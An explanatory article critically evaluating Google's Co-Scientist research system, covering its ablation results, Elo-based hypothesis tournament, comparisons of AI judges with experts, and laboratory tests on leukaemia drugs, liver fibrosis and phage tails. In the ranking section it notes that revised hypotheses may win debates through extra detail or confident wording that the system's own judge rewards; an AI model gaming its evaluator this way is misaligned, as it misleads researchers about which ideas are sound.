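Gottweis and colleagues tested the system with and without particular components, using research ideas in some tests and GPQA in others. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators call the questions "Google-proof", meaning that a web search does not readily give the answer.

In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues tested the system on exam questions, which have known answers but are very different from open research problems. They entered questions from GPQA diamond, an especially hard subset of GPQA, as research goals and checked the system's responses against the answer key.

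Several of the results use AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The results also use precision, which is the share of the answers a system selects as correct that are correct.

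| Component | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Reflection agent | Novelty score for already published ideas, out of 10 (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Search for the Reflection agent | Correctness score for the same ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Search for the Reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
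| Evolution agent | Quality score for research hypotheses | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on a dataset the researchers built | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA diamond | 0.629 | 0.634 |

Search changed the novelty scores most, and this is probably its most important effect for users. Without search, the agent gave published ideas a novelty score of more than 6 out of 10. With search, the average fell to 2.38. A laboratory relying on the higher scores could have spent months repeating published work.

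However, all the ideas in that test were old, so a reviewer that gave everything a low novelty score would have done just as well. The paper's methods section gives no matching figure for new ideas. The rise in the correctness score has a similar weakness. All the ideas were known to be correct, so a more generous reviewer would also have raised the score.

AUC avoids this problem because it uses both correct and incorrect answers. On GPQA, search raised AUC by only 0.008, but GPQA consists of questions chosen to be hard to answer by searching. Search would probably help more with judging correctness when the evidence relevant to a research goal is in published papers.

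The evidence that revision helps is stronger. The Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA by 4.5 percentage points, and because those questions have an answer key, more persuasive writing alone can't explain the improvement. The rise in the quality score is harder to interpret because the system evaluates its own hypotheses and might give higher scores to longer or more polished ones.

Without feedback from the Meta-review agent, the reviews were barely better than chance on the researchers' own dataset. The feedback raised their AUC by 0.076. On GPQA diamond the gain was only 0.005, which might not appear again if the test were repeated.

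The final AUC values matter more to a user than the gains. Even with search, the reviewer scored the wrong answer higher in about 35 of every 100 pairs on GPQA. With feedback from the Meta-review agent, it did so in about 40 of every 100 pairs on the researchers' own dataset. Reviews of this quality can improve a large pool of hypotheses over many rounds, but a favourable review of one hypothesis is weak evidence that it is correct.

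The paper's methods section gives less detail about the other components. Gottweis and colleagues report that using several generation methods helped produce correct hypotheses. They also found that the Proximity agent's similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in quality between hypotheses, and they conclude that the agent ensures the problem is explored comprehensively. The correlation suggests that the agent measures something meaningful, but it can't show whether the system has overlooked a whole line of explanation.

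### The model behind the product

These tests used Gemini 2.0, like the paper's other experiments, and the test of search on GPQA used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper version. Google doesn't name a model on its help page for Hypothesis Generation, and Google DeepMind wrote only "Gemini" in its launch post. Google Cloud's documentation for the business version, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, also gives no version number.

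The design seems to have changed less than the model. Google Cloud lists the same Supervisor and six agents as the *Nature* paper, with the same jobs. But if the product runs on a newer model, the test results would not carry over unchanged. For instance, a stronger model might depend less on the Meta-review agent's feedback, or use it better.

A researcher with access can run a small version of the novelty test on the current product. The simplest way is to enter a published but little-known idea from their own field as a hypothesis to evaluate, then check whether the original paper appears in the report. Testing one idea from an open-access journal and another from behind a paywall would also show whether the gap in the literature search affects their field.

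## How hypotheses are ranked, and what the ranking measures

Co-Scientist's Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, picks the better one and adjusts both Elo ratings. After many matches, the ratings determine the order of the hypotheses in the goal report. They also affect which hypotheses the system develops, because the Evolution agent revises highly rated ones. If the Ranking agent rates the wrong kind of hypothesis too highly, the run will produce more of that kind.

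### How the tournament works

A new hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, since 100 hypotheses make 4,950 pairs, so Gottweis and colleagues designed the agent to focus mostly on the top-ranked hypotheses. It compares these in simulated debates that run for several turns and concentrate on novelty, correctness and testability. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn. Both kinds of comparison end with a decision about which hypothesis is better.

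The agent favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones, so a strong new hypothesis can rise quickly. A hypothesis that loses its first matches has fewer chances to recover. A rating close to 1200 may mean that a hypothesis wins about half its matches, or that it has had very few.

### From wins to ratings

Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess. Before each match, the ratings give an expected score for each side, which is roughly its chance of winning. The standard formula is:

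Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, the winner's result counts as 1 and the loser's as 0, and each rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

New rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The constant K sets how far a single match can move a rating. The example below uses K = 32, a common value in chess, but Co-Scientist may use a different value.

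Suppose the wine-yeast group's run has produced two new hypotheses, one about a sugar-transport protein and one about membrane damage. The tool first compares them with each other, and the transport hypothesis wins. It then compares the transport hypothesis with the current leader, which is about bacterial signals and has a rating of 1416, and the transport hypothesis wins again.

| Match | Hypothesis | Rating before | Expected score | Result | Rating after |
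|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Transport | 1200 | 0.50 | Win | 1216 |
| First | Membrane damage | 1200 | 0.50 | Loss | 1184 |
| Second | Transport | 1216 | 0.24 | Win | 1240 |
| Second | Bacterial signals | 1416 | 0.76 | Loss | 1392 |

In the second match, the transport hypothesis trailed the leader by 200 points, so the formula gave it a 24% chance of winning. It won and gained 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. The leader would have gained only about 8 points by winning.

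The same formula converts the rating gaps in a goal report into expected wins. A lead of 50 points corresponds to about 57 expected wins in 100 matches, 100 points to 64, and 400 points to 91. With K at 32, a single match between two equally rated hypotheses opens a gap of 32 points, so a researcher should not read much into a difference of that size.

With these formulas, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating of all the hypotheses in a run stays at 1200, however good or bad they are. Even a run that produced only poor ideas would have a leader with a high rating, so a researcher can't use ratings to compare ideas from different runs.

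The preference for matching similar hypotheses can also make ratings harder to compare between groups. If the transport hypotheses were matched only with each other, and the membrane hypotheses were too, both groups would average 1200, even if every transport hypothesis were better. The best membrane hypothesis could then have the same rating as the best transport hypothesis. Co-Scientist does match hypotheses from different groups, but less often, so the ranking is probably more reliable for choosing between two versions of an idea than between two different explanations.

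### Why the leaders debate

A language model comparing two texts may favour one because of its position in the prompt. For example, it may tend to choose whichever text comes first, and change its answer when someone reverses the order. In a tournament, this order bias can give a hypothesis points unrelated to its merits.

Gottweis and colleagues use debates partly to reduce this bias. Debates probably help because the model has to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of both hypotheses over several turns, so their original order should affect its decision less than it would in an immediate choice.

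A debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison prompt and reduced order bias, although the methods section gives no figures for either improvement. Lower-ranked hypotheses don't get a multi-turn debate, so order probably affects their ranking more.

A researcher choosing between two closely ranked ideas can check for order bias by asking any capable chatbot which idea is better, then asking again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the answer changes, the chatbot's answers don't reliably favor either idea.

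### Do higher-rated answers tend to be right?

In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues also used the GPQA diamond exam questions to check the ratings. They sorted all the system's responses into 50-point bands by Elo rating and calculated the share of correct responses in each band.

Easy questions could have distorted this comparison if they supplied most of the highly rated responses. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times without the rest of the system. They used its success rate to measure how difficult the questions in each band were.

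Higher-rated responses were generally more accurate. When the researchers took only the top-rated response to each question, 78.4% were correct. This is good evidence that the ratings are related to correctness, because the answer key did not come from the system.

The result may not carry over fully to research, where there is no answer key to check whether a new idea is true. Even on exam questions, the system's first choice was wrong more than one time in five.

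### Ratings rise during a run

The main evidence that longer runs help comes from 203 research goals that users had entered by 3 February 2025. Most were in biomedicine, and others were in fields such as mathematics and physics. Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded the highest rating and the average of the ten highest ratings among the hypotheses from each period. Both measures rose during the runs.

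Later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones in the Ranking agent's comparisons. They had less time to collect wins, so the rise doesn't come just from playing more matches.

It is less certain that the later hypotheses were better science. Many are revisions of earlier winners, written with feedback from the tournament, so the system could learn during a run which qualities the Ranking agent ranks highly. Some of the resulting changes would be real improvements, such as a clearer mechanism or the addition of a missing control. Others could be extra detail or more confident wording that wins debates without making the hypothesis more likely to be true.

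Gottweis and colleagues point out that the process does not directly optimize for the Elo rating, but the rating still influences what the agents write, through feedback from the tournament.

### Rival models and experts' guesses

For a harder comparison, seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals in their own fields. All had doctorates and worked as postdoctoral researchers or faculty members. Each goal specified the area of interest, the properties of a good solution and limits on experimental techniques. The experts also gave their own "best guess" at an answer.

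Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in a tournament with Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the output of five other models: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0. Co-Scientist eventually got higher ratings than the other models and the experts, but o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation and time.

The experts' best guesses are also a modest standard for comparison, because the experts supplied an opening idea while Co-Scientist could improve its work over a whole run. When the researchers gave Co-Scientist the experts' guesses to improve, the ratings of the revised versions at first rose much like those of its own hypotheses, then overtook them. Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that a researcher who already has an idea should include it in the goal.

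All these ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues warned beside the chart that the measure might favour attributes that don't match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy. The corresponding legend in *Nature* omits this warning and describes Co-Scientist's hypotheses as higher in quality than those of the experts and other models. The preprint's wording fits the evidence better.

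The rival models are also old by now, and more recent evidence is mixed on whether a system of agents produces better ideas than a model on its own. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals in pairs without knowing which system had written them. They made over 6,000 comparisons, covering 14 models and five agent systems.

One agent system, AI-Researcher, raised the rating of the model DeepSeek V3.2 from 1099.5 to 1276.5. By the standard formula, a system with that lead would win about 73% of matches against the model alone. The other four agent systems lowered the model's rating, which shows that adding agents can make a model's ideas worse. Chen and colleagues had switched off literature search to give every system the same information, so their test leaves out one of Co-Scientist's main advantages.

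### What the experts preferred

The experts who had written the goals reviewed the output for 11 of the 15, without knowing which system had produced it. They ranked Co-Scientist, o1 and the two Gemini models from 1 (best) to 4, and scored novelty and impact out of 5.

Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist came first on all three measures, with an average rank of 2.36 and scores of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

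Co-Scientist placed first, but its average rank was only slightly better than chance. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, each system's expected average rank would have been 2.5, for a total of 27.5 over the 11 goals. Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26, which is better by one and a half places in total.

Random rankings would often produce a clearer winner than the experts' rankings did. With 11 random rankings of four systems and no ties, the best-ranked system would typically have an average rank of about 2.1. The experts' rankings are therefore almost no evidence that they preferred Co-Scientist to a single model answering on its own.

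The novelty and impact scores are somewhat more encouraging, but they also come from only 11 goals. The error bars on the published chart show "probable errors", which cover about the middle half of the likely values, so they are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked four language models to rank the same systems. In the *Nature* paper, which covers 15 goals, all four models preferred Co-Scientist. In the preprint, which covers 11, they named only three as preferring it. The models may have responded to qualities that the human experts cared about less.

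### When a system grades its own work

Because Gemini 2.0 both wrote and judged the hypotheses, the same error about a disease could lead it to write a flawed hypothesis and then judge it favorably, even after a debate.

A model might also rate hypotheses higher because they match its own style. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested for this by measuring whether AI judges favoured systems built on models from their own family. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude-4.8, although Claude-4.8 agreed most closely with the judges' overall consensus.

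A preference for output from the same model family can't fully explain Co-Scientist's ratings, since two of the rivals on the 15 goals were also Gemini 2.0 models and Co-Scientist beat them too. However, unlike the rival models, Co-Scientist had revised its hypotheses during the run in response to the same kind of criticism that the Ranking agent applies.

Gottweis and colleagues offer three kinds of outside evidence for the ratings: the GPQA answers, the judgements of other language models, and the experts' preferences, which they say appear to agree with the ratings. The GPQA check is the most convincing. The experts' preferences add little because they only weakly distinguished the four systems.

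An Elo rating is also a single number, which works best when preferences are consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. Comparisons between research ideas may not follow this pattern. The transport hypothesis could beat the membrane hypothesis because it is newer, the membrane hypothesis could beat the bacterial one because it is easier to test, and the bacterial one could beat the transport hypothesis because it has better evidence.

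In that case, all three would end up with similar ratings if they met equally often, even though every match had a clear winner. If some pairs met more often than others, the order would depend partly on the schedule. Gottweis and colleagues accept that Elo has such limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking. They note that researchers have used it to rank patterns of moves in Go, and say they may consider extensions.

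Chen and colleagues fitted all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula for the chance of winning but doesn't depend on the order of the matches. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the results to get a margin of error for each rating. A similar margin in the goal report would help researchers see which differences in rank to ignore. The method wouldn't help with inconsistent preferences, because Bradley–Terry also gives each competitor a single number.

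### Do AI judges agree with experts?

Several groups have compared AI judgements of research ideas with those of human experts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an early comparison, in which Si and colleagues (2025) had more than 100 language technology researchers write and review ideas. Their AI system ranked its own ideas in a tournament much like Co-Scientist's, using a Swiss format that pairs ideas with similar scores in each round.

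*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which 50 paid participants with graduate training and relevant expertise compared ten pairs of finished reports from AI-run research projects. For *IdeaScientist*, two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems.

The largest study is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had 26 language models and research systems write hypotheses based on recent papers, then asked those papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who replied worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

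The table gives either the share of comparisons on which two judges agreed or a correlation. Guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Study | AI judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |
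| Chen and colleagues | 72.56% for the best judge on overall quality | 56.8% |
| *IdeaScientist* | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 for the top three judges | Correlation of 0.56 |
| Bao and colleagues | Correlation of 0.35 at most | 61%, from conference reviews of other papers |

Experts often disagree about research ideas, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. If each expert independently picks the better of two reports 70% of the time, two experts will agree on only 58% of pairs, because they must both be right or both be wrong. A perfect judge would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. By this rough calculation, the 68% in *The Alien Space of Science* is close to the maximum, but it comes from only ten pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

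The other high figures also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues used different measures for the two columns, so their result doesn't show that AI judges are better than experts. In *IdeaScientist*, the AI judges were compared with the average of two people's scores, which was an easier target than the experts had because averaging removes some individual quirks.

The low correlation that Bao and colleagues found is probably more relevant to users of Hypothesis Generation, because their scientists compared several ideas about one problem, usually in biology or medicine, and users make the same kind of choice when they read a goal report. It is easier to tell good proposals from bad ones when they come from nine systems of varying quality.

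But their judges were older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and they scored each idea separately. Most scores fell in the upper middle of the scale, which made it hard to tell the ideas apart. Co-Scientist avoids that problem by comparing two ideas directly. The study is therefore a good argument for a tournament, but we can't tell from it how well Co-Scientist's tournament would have done.

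AI judges seem to have particular trouble with feasibility. Chen and colleagues found the weakest agreement on feasibility and suggest that the models struggle to notice when a plausible idea has poor methods. Bao and colleagues found that a version of o4-mini that could search the web picked the more feasible of two ideas only 41% of the time. A laboratory should therefore check for itself whether a highly ranked experiment is practical.

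Training can improve an AI judge. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it then matched their preferences on 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for the probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. General-purpose models might therefore lack some aspect of scientific judgement that they could learn from enough examples.

Agreement with experts is still an imperfect goal, because a judge that learned their preferences perfectly would learn to favour familiar ideas. The same scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel.

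### Predicting which ideas will work

The better test of a ranking is whether highly ranked ideas succeed when someone tries them. Si and colleagues began to test this after their first study, in which reviewers rated AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and human ideas 4.84. They had researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, spending around 100 hours on each. Then 58 reviewers assessed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

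The AI ideas scored lower after people carried them out. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, changes made along the way don't explain the drop, because they affected only experimental details. More likely, the ideas had weaknesses that reviewers couldn't see in the proposals. An AI judge reading the same proposals might miss them too.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested prediction more directly in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of machine-learning ideas with published results and removed the results from the descriptions. A model then had to predict which idea in each pair had scored better on a particular benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods.

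GPT-5 picked the better idea in 61.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs left out near-ties, which would have been harder. A much smaller model reached 77.1% after the researchers trained it on examples with known outcomes, and 71.35% when they also trained it to explain its reasoning.

Gottweis and colleagues suggest that Co-Scientist could also learn from experimental results in future. Machine learning is an unusually easy field for this because researchers publish thousands of directly comparable scores. Mule and colleagues had 10,619 training pairs. A biology laboratory that tests a few of its hypotheses each year would need to pool its results, including failures, with those of many other laboratories to build a similar dataset.

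## Laboratory tests of the system's hypotheses

Gottweis and colleagues tried Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems. Two led to new experiments, on leukaemia drugs and on liver scarring. For the third, microbiologists gave the system a question whose answer they had already found but not yet published.

Several specialists who guided the system also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, including Yuan Guan and Gary Peltz of Stanford, who worked on the liver, and Tiago Costa and José Penadés of Imperial College London, who worked on the bacteria. The tests therefore show what the system did when committed collaborators used it, and are not independent trials.

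### How the leukaemia drugs were chosen

Drug repurposing means finding a new use for an existing drug. It can be quicker than developing a new one because doctors already know much about the drug's safety. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. After oncologists reviewed the system's predictions favourably, the team tested predictions for one cancer in the laboratory. They chose acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment.

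The oncologists chose five of the thirty top-ranked candidates. They looked for drugs that act on several processes, especially inflammation, metabolism and cell growth, and for earlier laboratory findings that made an effect on leukaemia plausible.

In a second round, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no supporting evidence from cell or animal studies. This time the system had no expert feedback and no scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. Gottweis and colleagues call this round autonomous, although experts again reviewed the list before choosing three candidates to test.

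| Drug | Round | Main use or status | Result in AML cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binimetinib | First | Melanoma | Inhibited |
| Pacritinib | First | Myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer | Inhibited |
| Cerivastatin | First | High cholesterol; withdrawn in 2001 | Inhibited |
| Pravastatin | First | High cholesterol | No inhibition reported |
| Dimethyl fumarate | First | Multiple sclerosis | No inhibition reported |
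| KIRA6 | Second | Laboratory compound, never approved | Inhibited, with large differences between cell lines |
| Nanvuranlat | Second | Experimental cancer drug | Limited effect |
| Leflunomide | Second | Rheumatoid arthritis | Limited effect |

Some of these compounds would be difficult to repurpose. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin from sale after patients died of muscle breakdown. KIRA6 has never been a medicine, so a company that wanted to give it to patients would have to start with the safety studies that repurposing is supposed to avoid.

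### What the first five drugs did

The researchers used four AML cell lines, MOLM-13, KG-1a, HL-60 and NOMO-1, which represent different subtypes of the disease. A cell line is a population of cells that a laboratory can keep growing indefinitely. For comparison, they included TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells, because a useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at doses that leave other cells mostly unharmed.

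The researchers measured this with the IC50 (half-maximal inhibitory concentration), which in these experiments is the concentration at which a drug cuts cell viability by half. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. The values are in nanomolar (nM), or billionths of a mole per litre.

Binimetinib gave the best result of the five. Its IC50 was as low as 2 nM in the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, and much higher in TK6.

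Binimetinib had the most history of the candidates, and doctors had already tried it in a phase II trial, a mid-stage test of whether a drug works in patients. On its own, it did little for people with relapsed AML who had mutations in the RAS genes and had already been through many treatments. Co-Scientist's new proposal was to use it earlier, as part of a patient's first treatment, and without genetic testing to select patients. The cell experiments support the older idea that binimetinib can act on AML cells, but they can't show whether newly diagnosed patients would do better than the patients in the trial.

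### KIRA6 and the control cells

KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope when misfolded proteins build up. According to Co-Scientist's own review, other researchers had explored IRE1α as a target in AML, but not with this compound. The system rated the idea as moderately novel. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that its novelty ratings are sensible, and this one does seem fair.

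The laboratory results varied widely. The last column of the table gives the IC50 of the control cells divided by that of each leukaemia line, so a figure above 1 means the leukaemia cells were more sensitive.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 IC50 | Control IC50 ÷ this IC50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | AML | 10 nM | 18 |
| NOMO-1 | AML | 144 nM | 1.25 |
| TK6 | Control | 180 nM | 1 |
| HL-60 | AML | 870 nM | 0.21 |
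| MOLM-13 | AML | 1,750 nM | 0.10 |

KIRA6 was much more potent against KG-1a than against the TK6 control cells. The difference was small for NOMO-1. HL-60 and MOLM-13 were both less sensitive than the control, and halving the viability of MOLM-13 took almost ten times the concentration needed for TK6. In a patient whose leukaemia behaved like MOLM-13, the drug could seriously harm other cells before it had much effect on the cancer.

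The paper emphasises the 18-fold gap for KG-1a, which it calls a potential therapeutic window, a range of doses that would harm the cancer but spare healthy cells. It suggests that blocking IRE1α may work best against primitive leukaemia cells that resemble stem cells, as KG-1a does. This idea is reasonable to test next, but the researchers proposed it to explain a pattern in four cell lines that depends heavily on one of them. Testing more lines of primitive AML cells would show whether the pattern holds, as would testing healthy blood-forming cells from bone marrow. These healthy cells are a more relevant comparison than TK6 because they are the ones a leukaemia drug most needs to spare.

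The paper reports that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had limited effects in MOLM-13, the cell line in which KIRA6 did worst. If KIRA6 had been tested only in MOLM-13, it would have looked like a failure too. The paper supports a count of one success in three, but the two drugs that failed may not have had the same chance to succeed.

### Seven combinations

Doctors often treat cancer with several drugs at once, partly because cells that survive one may die from another. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three, which is too many to test. A system that could pick out a few good combinations from the literature would save a lot of work.

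The researchers asked Co-Scientist for drug combinations that would be synergistic against AML, meaning that the drugs have a greater effect together than expected from their separate effects. They tested seven combinations in the cell lines MOLM-13 and KG-1a. In MOLM-13, most responses were synergistic, both for pairs such as JNJ-64619178 with selinexor and for three-drug combinations such as JQ1, olaparib and MSA2.

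In KG-1a, the results were a mixture of synergy and antagonism (drugs partly cancelling each other out). The researchers think this is probably due to the genetic make-up of KG-1a, which resists chemotherapy and has a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from multiplying.

These results are hard to translate into a success rate. The combinations were least dependable in the resistant cell line, and resistant leukaemias are where oncologists would most like help. Synergy is also weak evidence of safety, since two drugs can be synergistic in healthy cells too. Gottweis and colleagues say that further work must establish which patients would respond, and argue that the results show the system can find new combinations without large-scale screening. But they tested only the system's suggestions. If seven randomly chosen combinations of known cancer drugs had also been mostly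 synergistic in MOLM-13, the system would not have reduced the amount of screening needed.

### Planning for patients

The researchers then asked Co-Scientist to work out which patients might benefit, using a framework that covered age and other patient characteristics, genetic risk, laboratory results, safety and how the body processes each drug.

For binimetinib, the system selected frail patients who had already had many treatments. Its rationale was that azole antifungals, which people with leukaemia often take, should affect binimetinib less than several of the newer AML drugs. The antifungals interfere with CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down those drugs, but the body clears binimetinib mainly through a different enzyme, UGT1A1.

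A pharmacist could check this reasoning, which involves a practical detail that a laboratory scientist might overlook. However, it seems to conflict with Co-Scientist's earlier proposal. The system had suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients after the drug performed poorly in heavily treated ones, but now it recommended heavily treated patients. Both proposals could make sense if, for instance, the new group had no RAS mutations or took binimetinib with another drug. Still, avoiding an interaction makes a drug easier to give but does not make it more effective.

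The researchers did all the leukaemia work in cell cultures. They describe it as a check on whether the system's ideas are viable, and warn that good results in cells do not guarantee good results in patients, where the drug also has to reach the cancer at a tolerable dose.

### Three targets for liver fibrosis

Fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in an organ. In the liver it can follow years of infection, heavy drinking or metabolic disease, and doctors have few drugs that reverse it.

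The Stanford group asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes might drive fibrosis. Epigenetic changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Experts chose three of the system's top-ranked hypotheses, each about a type of protein that makes or reads such changes: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. The system also identified drugs that act on these proteins. Guan and colleagues describe the targets in a separate 2025 paper in *Advanced Science*.

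The group tested the drugs on human hepatic organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of liver cells, and followed the cells with live imaging. Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that US regulators had already approved for a form of lymphoma. The researchers also report signs that liver cells regenerated.

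Organoids from human cells are a more realistic test than a cancer cell line, because they reproduce the scarring itself and some of the tissue's structure. But they lack a blood supply and most of the immune system, and an experiment lasting days or weeks can only imitate a disease that develops over years. Vorinostat can also lower the platelet count, which is already low in many people with advanced liver disease. It is approved for cancer, but cancer patients accept harsher side effects, so that approval doesn't settle whether the drug would be suitable for people with liver disease.

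### Were the fibrosis targets new?

Gottweis and colleagues call the three targets novel. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, disputed this in *New Scientist* in March 2025, when Google had released only the preprint. He said that the drugs were all well known to reduce fibrosis and that the work contained nothing new.

Earlier research on HDAC inhibitors supports him. Researchers reported as early as 1999 that one of them, trichostatin A, stopped rat liver cells from turning into the type that produces scar tissue. A specialist who asked for epigenetic drugs against liver fibrosis would have expected HDAC inhibitors on the list.

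The *Nature* paper, published more than a year after this criticism, still uses the word "novel". It presents the work as connecting two fields, because vorinostat is a cancer drug and Co-Scientist proposed it for a disease that cancer specialists do not treat. Drug repurposing is meant to make such connections, and the organoid results add evidence from human tissue. But earlier researchers had already linked this class of drugs to liver fibrosis. Co-Scientist picked a promising member of a known class, which is useful but a much smaller contribution than discovering a target.

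The disagreement comes partly from the word "novel". A hypothesis can be novel because nobody has tested that drug in that tissue, or because nobody has thought of the mechanism. A researcher who sees the word in a goal report would do better to search for the disease with the whole class of drugs, since a search for the single drug may find nothing.

### The phage-tail hypothesis

The third test concerned a puzzle about how genes spread among bacteria. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They use phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to move to other cells.

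A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but has no tail. Most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, largely because their tails fit only certain cells, yet closely related cf-PICIs are found in species as different as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Penadés's group wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to such different species.

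The group had already found the answer in experiments it had not yet published. A cf-PICI's capsid can attach to the tails of different phages, and each kind of tail gives it access to different bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the problem without this result. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to expand their range of hosts.

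Penadés had spent most of a decade on the problem. In a talk described in Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, one of the system's developers, said that Penadés's first reaction was to e-mail Google to ask whether it had got into his computer.

The group's decade and Co-Scientist's two days did not cover the same work. The decade included the experiments that confirmed the answer, and Co-Scientist did none of those. If the laboratory hadn't already known which hypothesis was right, the system's would still have been one of several candidates. The group had also found a good question. Before Co-Scientist was given the problem, specialists had established that the same elements occurred in different species and that this needed explaining.

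Still, a strength of the test is that no paper contained the answer, so the system could not have found it in one. The researchers also already knew the answer, so they did not have to judge whether the hypothesis was plausible.

### How much the earlier papers gave away

The main objection is that Co-Scientist was given most of the answer. In 2023, Penadés's group published a paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* that described cf-PICIs as stealing phage tails to spread in nature. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the material given to the system included this paper. Anyone who had read it and was then asked how cf-PICIs reach so many species might well suggest that they take tails from many phages.

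Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print, but said they were scattered across different publications and the system had put them together. He also said that his team had tried other AI systems on the problem and none had found the answer, which suggests that the step was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

A mistaken assumption may also explain why people missed the hypothesis. In 2023, the group thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of a phage infecting the same cell. It later discovered that the capsids can also pick up tails outside the cell. The assumption gave experts a reason to reject the right hypothesis, but it would not have deterred a system that gave it little weight. Ignoring an expert assumption helped in that case because the assumption was wrong, but it would lead to bad hypotheses where the assumption was correct.

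The objection therefore reduces the achievement but does not remove it. The system drew the right inference from published work before the people who knew that work best had announced it. This description is more accurate than that of Gottweis and colleagues, who write that the system had "only minimal background information" and independently arrived at a groundbreaking finding. The result is a relevant success for a tool meant to connect scattered findings, and a researcher can reasonably hope for something similar on a question where the necessary findings are already published. There is much less reason to expect an answer that depends on a fact nobody has yet observed.

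Co-Scientist also produced four other hypotheses about the cf-PICIs. According to Air Street Press, the laboratory had never considered one of them and is now working on it. The result could be more informative than the original match because nobody knows the answer yet.

### Compared with what?

None of the published leukaemia tests included drugs chosen by another method. The researchers could have compared the three successes out of five with results for five drugs picked at random from the 2,300, or for five that oncologists had picked without seeing the system's list.

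Without a comparison group, how impressive the result is depends on how often an ordinary drug would pass the same test, and many drugs harm cells in a dish if the concentration is high enough. If 20% of the drugs an oncologist might sensibly choose would inhibit AML cells, five choices would include at least three successes about 6% of the time, and the system's record would look fairly impressive. If the share were 40%, this would happen about 32% of the time. With only five drugs tested, three successes are also compatible, by a standard calculation, with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

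The three successes could also have come from a poor ranking if the oncologists were good at picking the best candidates from a mediocre list. Testing a few of the twenty-five candidates they rejected would have helped distinguish the oncologists' contribution from the system's.

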